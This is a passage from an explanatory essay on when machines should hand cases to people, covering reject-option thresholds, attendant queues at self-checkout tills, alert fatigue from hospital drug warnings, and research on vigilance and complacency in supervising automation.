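Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and handing the case to staff carries a loss of 0.2. If the probability that the correct answer is "yes" is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for answering "yes" and p for answering "no". Handing over has the lowest expected loss when both of these exceed 0.2, so the program should answer "no" when p is below 20%, answer "yes" when p is above 80%, and hand over everything in between. If a handover carries a loss of more than 0.5, the program should never hand over, because the more likely answer always has an expected loss of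 0.5 or less.

The till's rule has only the lower of these two limits. However high the camera system's confidence score for an unscanned chicken, the till doesn't charge for it, and a person has to sort it out. A shop could add an upper limit above which the till charges for the item automatically, but the shop would then need to know how much harm a wrongful charge does.

Chow assumed that the program has the true probabilities. Real systems produce a score, and a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such cases are faulty. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate for estimated scores.

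A shop can still use a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the limit a case falls. With limits of 20% and 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A shop can take a few hundred past flags, group them by score, and count how many in each group the attendants confirmed. If they confirmed 30% of the flags scored around 0.9, the shop would compare 30% with the cut-off. The count is only as accurate as the attendants' checks, and it leaves out cases the system never flagged, which need separate audits.

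The reject option applies the same penalty to every handover, so the decision to call a person depends only on how uncertain the machine's prediction is. Learning to defer also takes account of how well the person would do on the case. A camera may be unable to tell organic bananas from ordinary ones once the sticker has come off, but an attendant can't either, so a call would waste time. The camera's prediction might be less uncertain for an item with a smudged label, but a call would still be worthwhile because a person can read the label at a glance. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, trace the approach to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, which train the program and the handover rule together.

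Saketos and colleagues study a system in which a language model answers questions and a human expert checks some of the answers. The system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends that answer to the expert. If it overestimates its accuracy on one kind of question early on, it stops sending those questions and gets no feedback that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for any kind of question with little feedback, so that more of these go to the expert at first.

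*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach to payment fraud, leaving a range of scores to human analysts until randomised audits have produced enough evidence to justify automating those decisions. A retailer could do the equivalent for tills by starting with a low threshold in a few stores and raising it as the results come in.

### How long customers wait

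So far, we have counted the cost of a visit as 45 seconds of the attendant's wages. That is right only if the attendant is free when the till raises an alert. Otherwise the customer waits, and so does everybody who needs the attendant afterwards.

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate. Let λ be the average number of calls an hour and μ the number that one attendant can clear in an hour. The attendant is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average wait before they reach a customer is

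ρ / (μ − λ)

At 45 seconds a case, μ is 80. Three levels of demand give these results:

| Calls an hour | Attendant busy | Average wait | Extra waiting for other customers from one more call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 135 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 405 seconds | 67.5 minutes |

Going from 60 calls an hour to 72 adds a fifth to the work but triples the wait. Calls arrive at random, so they bunch, and an attendant handling 72 an hour is busy 90% of the time and has little time to clear one bunch before the next. A manager who sees the remaining six idle minutes an hour might still think the attendant could take on a little more.

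The last column, calculated as λ/(μ − λ)², shows the total delay that one more call in the hour causes for all other customers. This delay is small at 40 calls an hour, but at 72, one extra flag adds more than an hour to other customers' combined waiting time.

Small improvements shorten the wait just as disproportionately. If better barcodes remove 12 of the 72 calls, the average wait drops from 405 seconds back to 135. If the shop instead adds a second attendant and the two share all 72 calls, the average wait falls to about 11 seconds.

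The model is rough. It assumes that calls arrive independently, that most jobs are short and a few are long, and that nobody gives up. If every job took exactly 45 seconds, the waits would halve. The model also has no limit on the number of tills, so at 72 calls an hour it implies that eight customers are waiting for the attendant on average, which is impossible with six machines. In a real store, a stalled till makes no further calls, so the wait for the attendant stays shorter than 405 seconds. But most of the tills are then blocked, and other customers have to wait in line for a free one.

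Longer tasks are a particular problem because they leave attendants less time for other work. Scandit cites a German retailer whose random spot checks can take more than two minutes each, so ten an hour could take up a third of an attendant's time. ECR Retail Loss warned in its 2022 report that staff who must audit handheld-scanner customers while also watching fixed tills will be tempted to cut the audits short.

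### What attendants report

About 63% of the 6,170 attendants in that survey said they either could not cope with their tills or could cope only when it was quiet. This is roughly what we would expect from the queue model where a shop sets staffing by the average hour. Most of the attendants, after all, worked alone and dealt with weight alerts "many times an hour", on top of age checks and security tags.

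Shops often set staffing by the number of tills per attendant. Among attendants who worked alone, 38% had seven or more machines, while 84% of all respondents thought they could manage no more than six well. Of those with one to four machines, 47% said they could manage, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. The formula for the wait, however, doesn't include the number of tills. Ten tills in a shop that sells no alcohol and has no bagging scales may produce fewer calls than four in a busy supermarket on a Friday evening. ECR Retail Loss recommends that shops also consider the volume of transactions, how it varies, and the types of alert in use.

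These answers are attendants' perceptions, collected from nine retailers that volunteered. One retailer supplied 3,072 of the responses, about half the total. Attendants also have an interest in having more colleagues. Of those asked, 96% said extra staff would be effective, but the report notes that anyone would want more help. Training may also account for some of the difference, since 42% of trained attendants said they could monitor all their customers, compared with 24% of those who had no training or weren't sure.

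"Many times an hour" is too vague to use in a formula, because it might mean eight or thirty. But a shop needn't rely on memory, because a till can record when it called an attendant, when the attendant logged in and when the sale resumed. Those three times give the call rate, the wait and the length of the job. ECR Retail Loss urged retailers in 2022 to start measuring alert waits.

Attendants also partly blamed the waits for violence and verbal abuse, which about a third of those who answered the question said occurred at least weekly. An honest customer who has waited five minutes at a flashing till is much angrier than one whom an attendant cleared at once, so the alert threshold *a* shouldn't stay at €1 either.

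### Moving the threshold with the queue

If a call costs more when others are waiting, the till should require stronger evidence before calling staff at busy times. Suppose the shop values its customers' waiting time at €6 an hour, another assumed figure. At 40 calls an hour, one more call then adds 15 cents of other customers' time to the 22.5 cents of wages, which raises the cut-off for a missed scan from 35% to 39%. At 60 calls an hour, the cut-off is 61%. At 72, the extra waiting costs €6.75, so a call about a €2.50 item isn't worthwhile even if the missed scan is certain, though a call about a walkaway still is.

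Saketos and colleagues prove a more exact version of this. Their system should hand a case to the expert only if the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra future delay the case will cause. The threshold therefore depends on how many cases are already in the queue. In tests with mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert could answer each question before the next one arrived, but it made a large difference when the expert was slower. They assume that the expert is always right, which is unrealistic for most reviewers, especially tired ones.

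Thieves may learn to exploit this rule. If the till lets more pass without an alert at six o'clock on a Friday, they may choose to come then. Edwards's design guards against this by tightening the weight check when the attendant is busy, but it also calls the attendant more often. Prompts and exit gates are a better way to respond to suspected theft at such times, because they don't need the attendant.

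*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when there are too few reviewers to check payments for fraud. It simulates Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, in which nobody can reverse a transfer once it settles. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night while an analyst reviews it. If no analyst gets to it in time, the payment goes through.

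One study compared two rules for choosing which payments to hold. The fixed rule used a constant threshold and also blocked the most suspicious payments without review. The queue-aware rule raised its threshold as the queue grew. With six analysts, nearly all alerts were answered under both rules. Fraudsters kept 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule, largely because outright blocks use no analyst time. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unread, compared with 12% of the queue-aware rule's, and fraudsters kept about 32% of the money under the fixed rule and 31% under the queue-aware rule.

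The queue-aware rule protected the bank against a shortage of staff but did not beat the fixed rule overall. An early run with four analysts suggested that it might perform better, but Zeimarani and colleagues could not confirm this in ten new simulated worlds. All of these results depend on assumptions about how fast and how accurately analysts work, such as a typical six minutes a case.

Even with a good scoring model, only about 6% of the alerts under the fixed rule were correct. That rate would be unworkable for detecting missed scans at a checkout. But the average accepted fraud claim on Pix was R$1,975 in 2025, so it is worth having an analyst review many innocent payments to find one fraud.

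In the simulation, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when the same total hours followed the pattern of payments. A shop can use its till logs to match attendants' hours to demand in the same way, for example by moving an attendant from a quiet Tuesday morning to the Friday peak, before it pays for more hours or a better camera.

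Some American chains have gone further and restricted the use of self-checkout. According to Biz New Orleans' *Retailers Rethink Self-Checkout*, Dollar General converted some or all of its self-checkouts to staffed ones in about 12,000 stores in 2024, limited the rest to five items and spent more on staff. Target set a limit of ten items in most of its stores and reported in May 2025 that total transaction times across staffed and self-service tills had fallen by nearly 8%.

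## Keeping alerts worth answering

After enough false alarms, people answer fewer alerts or answer them more slowly, including the real ones. This is usually called alert fatigue, a lasting fall in proper responses to alerts caused by too many alerts or irrelevant ones. The calculations for thresholds and queues assume every visit is equally careful, so they overestimate how well an attendant searches a bag after clearing ten false alarms.

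Hospitals have studied alert fatigue far more than shops have, mostly in software that warns doctors about drugs. Their records are very large but hard to interpret, because a doctor who dismisses nearly every warning may be worn out or may be right. Laboratory results are easier to interpret because the experimenter knows which alarms were true.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, studied what he called the false alarm effect, in which a warning that comes to nothing makes the next one less credible. *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, an earlier paper by Hess and Breznitz, describes an experiment in which 96 people waited six minutes for an electric shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. In those last seconds their heart rates indicated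 less fear, although the shock was just as certain. Nobody received a false warning, but the experiment shows how Breznitz could measure whether people took a threat seriously.

However, a busy person might stop fearing an alarm and still answer it. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so when a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

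Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching. It is hard to defend, even though it feels like a fair compromise. If the alarms look alike, each has the same chance of being true, so either all of them are worth answering or none are. Someone who answers a random quarter of them wastes effort on false alarms and ignores three-quarters of the true ones.

This can reverse the effect of a more sensitive alarm. Take the narrow and wide tolerances from the earlier bagging-scale example, and suppose that attendants look properly at only as many flags as are usually right, and choose them at random:

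| | Narrow tolerance | Wide tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Unscanned items flagged | 150 | 100 |
| False alarms | 490 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 51% |
| Items found if attendants check every flag | 150 | 100 |
| Items found if attendants match | 35 | 51 |

The wide tolerance flags fewer unscanned items, but attendants find more of them. The table probably exaggerates this effect, because real attendants don't choose at random and can often see a handbag on the scale from a distance. Still, a shop that tightens the tolerance and counts only the extra flags could be losing more goods than before.

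### Compliance and reliance

People also respond to an alarm system when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found signs of two separate kinds of trust, compliance and reliance. Meyer developed the distinction into a general account in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means leaving things alone when there is no alert. An attendant who walks over to a flashing till is complying, and one who restocks the carrier bags because no till is flashing is relying.

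In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a machine raises many false alarms but never misses a fault, staff can still trust that there is no fault when no alarm sounds.

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens first tested this with pilots flying a simulated drone, who looked for targets while an alarm helped them watch four gauges. More misses by the alarm affected only reliance, but more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, though the statistical evidence was weak. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues added eye tracking to a similar task in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, and found that false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other work.

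A third experiment, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), gave clearer results. In it, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 short trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 trials when nothing was wrong. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but caught only eight failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

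| Alarm | Agreed with true alarms | Agreed with false alarms | Time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 96% | – | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 35% | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 100% | – | 0.37 seconds |

(The time for the group without an alarm comes from the matching trials.)

The students who had many false alarms still responded to the alarm, but they took about four times as long to act on a true one, apparently because they read the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly accepted a third of the false ones. They also steered badly while the alarm was silent, which suggests they kept glancing at the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure. They were slower and less accurate at spotting failures than the students who had no alarm, although 56% of their alarms were true.

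Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage because people notice them immediately, whereas they may never discover a miss. Each group had only eight students, and one was dropped from the analysis. For a shop, an alert with a precision of 56% may still be better than none, because an attendant with eight tills can't see into every basket, whereas the students could read the gauge for themselves.

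### What override rates can show

Most of the field evidence comes from warnings that two drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, preprint, November 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

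High override rates don't prove fatigue, though writers on the subject often treat them as proof. The right rate depends on how many alerts deserve attention. If 5% of alerts matter, a careful doctor who reads each one and makes no mistakes overrides 95% of them. A doctor who dismisses them all unread has an override rate only five percentage points higher, but misses every alert that matters.

An article from Pharmaceutical Press reports that over ten months in one emergency department, only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and in most cases their response was appropriate. But they would have been right 354 times if they had dismissed every alert unread, so checking whether they were paying attention requires looking at how they responded to the 28 appropriate alerts.

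Few studies make that check, and their results vary widely. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. The reasons doctors give for overriding don't help much either. A common one is "Will monitor", but a study cited in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the doctor had promised it.

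The override rate depends on how researchers count. Some count only the buttons that a doctor clicks in the warning window. Others also search the patient's record for a later change, such as a lower dose. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both methods. In one of them, the override rate was 82% by the first method and 53% by the second. The second method overstates the alerts' effect, because it also counts changes that the doctor would have made anyway.

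### Measuring fatigue

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for a better measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Only one defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

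The number of alerts probably does affect how staff respond to them. The narrative review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more, than nurses with fewer than ten. But busy shifts bring more alerts and also tire nurses in other ways, and a nurse might handle 20 useful alerts better than five useless ones.

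Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes. Either accepting or overriding an alert can be appropriate, so a doctor who dismisses a worthless alert isn't marked down. Comparison with a baseline helps distinguish fatigue from a failure to understand the alert, which may produce poor responses from the first day and calls for training or a clearer message. A sustained fall is also less likely than a brief one to reflect a single hard week. Researchers still have to test the measure, and somebody must judge which responses were appropriate. Newton and co-workers (2026), who interviewed junior doctors, would add clinicians' own accounts of fatigue.

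A quicker check needs only override rates for each type of alert. Doctors who have stopped reading alerts will dismiss every type about equally often, so similar rates across types would point to fatigue. The most relevant type would then have the highest share of wrong overrides, because more of its alerts deserved an answer. In a study that Ray and colleagues describe, however, override rates differed between types, and interaction warnings had the highest share of wrong overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors may have read these warnings and underestimated the danger. Showing fewer warnings wouldn't correct that, but stating the danger more clearly might.

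Overrides of drug-allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama look much more like alert fatigue. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 of these alerts in 2023, about 11 per patient involved. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The override rate was also almost the same whether the drug ordered was the one in the patient's allergy record or only a related one.

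Equal rates aren't conclusive, because alerts of every type could be equally useless. Most of these patients had already taken the drug in question. But doctors also told Masud and colleagues that they could often predict false alerts and just picked a meaningless reason to get past them.

By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. They also overrode fewer alerts for the patients who break down these drugs most slowly. The acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, with no lasting fall in between. Acceptance doesn't show that a response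 was appropriate, but this pattern of overrides is what one would expect if clinicians were still reading the alert.

### Repairing and removing alerts

A hospital that wants fewer useless alerts should start with rules that fire at the wrong moment or for the wrong person, because it can fix them without losing any protection. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. They found about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of these produced nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023.

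The worst alert prompted staff to verify which medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It fired about 303,000 times, and 99% of the time nobody acted on it. Pharmacists and doctors share this job, and the alert went off whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, regardless of why the patient had come in.

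Four of the alerts, making up about 30% of overrides, stemmed from faulty design or overlapping duties. Another four, making up about 15%, were required by regulations, so the clinic couldn't simply delete them. A repair can go too far, so if the medicines alert waits for the pharmacist, it also needs a time limit in case the pharmacist never gets to the patient.

An alert rule can stop matching practice even if nobody edits it. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert that warns when a patient's isolation precautions don't match their infection. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the rule no longer fitted what staff were doing. A hospital therefore has to keep counting overrides for each rule, even after it has fixed the worst rules.

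The next candidates for removal are alerts that the patient's record contradicts. In the Alabama data, 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, which would cut the average from 11 per patient to roughly three to five.

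The lower figure is safer. If the patient took the drug only before the allergy entry, that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose shows only that a nurse gave the drug, not that the patient tolerated it. The evidence is also somewhat circular, since a prescriber who overrides alerts out of habit creates the history of "tolerated" doses that would justify suppressing the next alert.

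Prescribers at the hospital accepted only 1,074 of the 101,492 alerts, and 718 of the accepted alerts were for a drug the patient had received before. Suppressing the full 70% would therefore remove two-thirds of the alerts that prescribers accepted. Some of the 718 may have led to needless changes, but the hospital would want to read a sample before switching these alerts off.

The same worry applies more strongly to software that learns which alerts each prescriber usually dismisses and then hides those alerts. If a doctor has been ignoring a true warning, the software learns to hide it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that only single-site studies have shown such systems to be feasible.

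### Ranking alerts and sending them elsewhere

Many hospitals rank the remaining alerts by severity, so that a deadly combination looks different from a minor one. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives results from a specialist hospital with three alert levels. The review system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder.

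These results don't establish that staff pay attention when an alert is marked as serious, because the hospital chose which problems to put at each level, and a mandatory alert presumably leaves little choice. The figures for reminders are more useful. The system showed 52,146 reminders and intercepted 517 prescriptions, or about one for every 100 reminders. When the hospital moved a category of problem down to the reminder level, more of those prescriptions went through. Downgrading an alert is therefore close to deleting it, and a hospital should be just as careful about doing so.

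In the studies that Hussain and colleagues reviewed, sending alerts to someone else was the only change that appeared to make prescribers accept more advice. Ranking alerts did not appear to help. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of advice from pop-ups that interrupted them, compared with 61.6% from the alternatives, most of which sent the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor.

Pharmacists can discard irrelevant alerts before anyone else sees them, and they can phone at a better moment and word the advice more politely than a pop-up. The comparison is rough, though, because it covers 15 pop-up systems and seven alternatives in different hospitals, and the pharmacists mostly handled particular problems such as antibiotics or doses for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors will probably accept a larger share of advice that a pharmacist has already filtered, even if they are no more attentive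 than before.

Sending alerts to pharmacists also sends them the false alarms. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) reports that excessive alerts reduce pharmacists' engagement too, and make them more likely to miss a severe warning. A hospital that redirects its alerts without fixing them first mostly shifts the fatigue to pharmacists, which is a good reason to leave this remedy until last.

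### Better prescribing and unproven benefits for patients

All this effort is worthwhile only if the alerts help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that prescribing improved in 58 of them. Alerts that used the patient's laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of the 11 studies that isolated their effect, compared with 5 of 10 for drug-interaction alerts.

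Alerts looked more effective in the weaker studies. Prescribing improved in 89% of the studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert was introduced, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%). Most of the before-and-after studies did not account for the time of year, though only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join.

Only ten or eleven studies (the review gives both numbers) measured what happened to patients. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. One found more infections after surgery, though within limits the researchers considered acceptable. Another tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The researchers stopped that trial early because the alert delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it and led doctors to stop warfarin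 by mistake for others.

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria, covered only interaction alerts, and found eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would change their decision, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a fourfold increase. The odds of the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent fell by 14%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 44% fall to a 34% rise.

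So the trials have neither shown nor ruled out that interaction alerts help patients. They are even less informative about deaths, because only 0.07% of patients without the alerts died. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 67,000 patients in each group, more than all eight studies had between them, to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of that rate. For now, the case for interaction alerts rests on the assumption that better prescriptions lead to healthier patients. That assumption is reasonable for dangerous drug combinations but much less so for the thousands of minor warnings.

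### What shops can borrow from hospitals

A till's override rate is even less informative than a hospital's, because attendants eventually clear nearly every block. A doctor can dismiss a warning with a click, but an attendant who has stopped caring still has to walk over and log in. The attendant's fatigue would show in clearing the screen without looking in the bag.

A shop can use its till records to compare, for each type of alert, how long attendants take between logging in and clearing the block, and how often an item gets scanned or removed. If attendants clear weight mismatches, missed-scan alerts and age checks equally fast, they may have stopped telling them apart. Speed alone proves little, since an attendant can spot a handbag on the scale in one second. A change over time is better evidence, so the shop should start recording when it installs the system, before false alarms have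 had much effect on attendants.

Repairing faulty rules should work well in shops too. The equivalent of the Mayo Clinic's 11 troublesome alerts is probably a few products whose weights on file are wrong, perhaps because the maker changed the packaging. If every customer who buys a certain brand of crisps sets off the scale, the shop should correct the weight on file. Rare mismatches on many different products are harder to remove, because some of them will be caused by unscanned goods.

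Suppressing alerts because staff cleared similar ones in the past is as risky at a till as in a hospital. Attendants may have cleared 200 alerts for a product without checking, so the clearances don't prove that the alerts were false. Before turning the alert off, a shop should fully rescan some of the baskets that trigger it.

The shop can't reduce the number of age checks, just as the Mayo Clinic can't delete its regulatory alerts. Unlike a false weight alert, an age prompt is accurate, since the customer really is buying wine. But attendants learn, correctly, that nearly all wine buyers are adults, which tempts them to stop looking at faces. The laboratory experiments used alarms that were either true or false, so they provide little evidence of how fast that happens.

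Shops can measure the outcome they care about more easily than hospitals can, because missed scans are common and a full rescan reveals them. If 3% of baskets contain an unscanned item and a new alert rule halves that rate, a retailer could usually detect the drop by rescanning about 1,500 baskets with the rule and 1,500 without it.

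## Supervising a machine that is usually right

An attendant who has just cleared ten false alarms knows that the till makes mistakes. Supervisors of a machine that is nearly always right see few such reminders, and they tend to catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

This can cancel the benefit of buying a better machine. Suppose a shop's camera system sends the manager 1,000 possible face matches a year, of which 100 are wrong. If the manager catches 80 of those, staff confront 20 innocent shoppers. The shop then installs a better system, and only 30 matches in 1,000 are wrong. If the manager now expects good matches and catches only 10 of the 30, staff still confront 20 innocent shoppers. These catch rates are invented, but experiments have produced differences about as large.

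Several things can lower the share of errors a supervisor catches. Attention fades during a long watch. People search less thoroughly for something they seldom find, even when they are fresh. And a supervisor who has other work will often do that instead. Any of these problems can occur without the others.

### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before missing too many. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, built a laboratory test, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer jumped twice the usual distance twelve times in each half-hour, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double jumps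 in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Most of the decline in Mackworth's test came within the first hour, so performance can drop well before a shift ends. But few attendants only watch. The test is closer to the job of a guard who spends an afternoon in front of camera screens.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, people decide more quickly that the next one has none.

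Some of those misses may have happened because volunteers pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers change their previous answer, and the effect of rarity almost disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, but they used harder pictures, closer to real baggage, and the effect returned.

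It also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a screening clinic's normal workload over several months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer.

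These experiments are the closest thing to evidence on how attendants respond to age prompts, but judging a face is a different task from searching a cluttered picture, so the percentages won't apply to attendants.

With face matching, accuracy creates the problem because it makes wrong matches rare. When the system is right 99 times in 100, the manager sees a wrong match as rarely as the tool appeared in the hardest of Wolfe's searches.

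### When the supervisor has other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. In the first, each person spent four half-hour sessions simultaneously keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick, managing the fuel, and supervising an automatic system that detected engine faults. When the system missed a fault, the person was supposed to notice it on the gauges.

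For some people, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either 56% or 88%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the faults that the variable automation missed, but only 33% of those that the constant automation missed. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the second experiment, people only had to supervise the automation, and they caught nearly all the faults it missed, whether its reliability varied or not. So the gauges weren't too hard to read, and half an hour of watching hadn't tired people out. The faults weren't rare either. People missed them only when they had other tasks that needed their eyes and hands and the automation's behaviour gave them no reason to keep checking it. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less often than its errors warrant.

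The experiment compared machines of steady reliability with machines whose reliability changed, not good machines with bad ones. But the reliability of a machine that is almost always right can't vary much, so anyone who supervises it is in the experiment's steady condition.

The faults were also far more frequent than most real ones. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the people with several tasks noticed. People were more likely to notice the failure when they had only the gauges to watch, and when it came in the first ten minutes rather than the last ten, so the effects of long watches and competing tasks can add up.

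An attendant has competing tasks, from checking driving licences to restocking the bags. Suppose a customer's trolley knocks a camera out of line, and the till stops flagging unscanned goods. From across the shop, that till looks the same as one whose customers are all honest. An attendant with time to watch may notice that till 4 hasn't sent an alert since lunch, but one answering 60 alerts an hour probably won't.

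When tills are reliable, a manager may well give the attendant other work, such as serving at the tobacco counter. These results suggest that the attendant will then supervise less well, because people supervised well when they had no other task. The extra service may still make the change worthwhile, but the manager should assume that silent faults will last longer.

### Is it complacency or good sense?

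In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had been too quick to blame the supervisor for missed faults. A missed fault doesn't prove that the supervisor checked too little, because anyone with several tasks must divide their attention, and even the best possible schedule of checks has gaps in which a fault can come and go. To demonstrate complacency, researchers must first work out how often a sensible person would check, then show that people checked less often.

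A small calculation shows how much force this has. Suppose a check costs c, a detector fails f times an hour on average, and each hour of an unnoticed failure costs d. If the attendant checks every h hours, a failure goes unnoticed for h/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

c/h + fdh/2

which is lowest when

h = √(2c / fd)

Suppose a check takes ten seconds of an €18-an-hour attendant's time, so c is five cents, and an unnoticed failure costs €2 an hour. If the detector fails once in 50 hours, the attendant should check it about every 95 minutes. If it fails once in 5,000 hours, they should check about every 16 hours. In the second case, a failure lasts eight hours on average before anyone discovers it, even when the attendant checks as often as they should.

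So it makes sense to check a more reliable machine less often, although its remaining failures will then go unnoticed for longer. Some of the apparent carelessness in the experiments may be this reasonable reduction in checking.

Reasonable trust in a reliable machine probably doesn't explain all the checks people skip. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) set the kind of standard for adequate checking that Moray and Inagaki asked for. Volunteers ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed its faults, and the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. People typically looked at fewer readings than that, and about a fifth of them accepted a wrong diagnosis. Moray and Inagaki could still answer that skipping a reading is reasonable when the software has been right every time so far. That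 depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, which volunteers in a simulation don't face.

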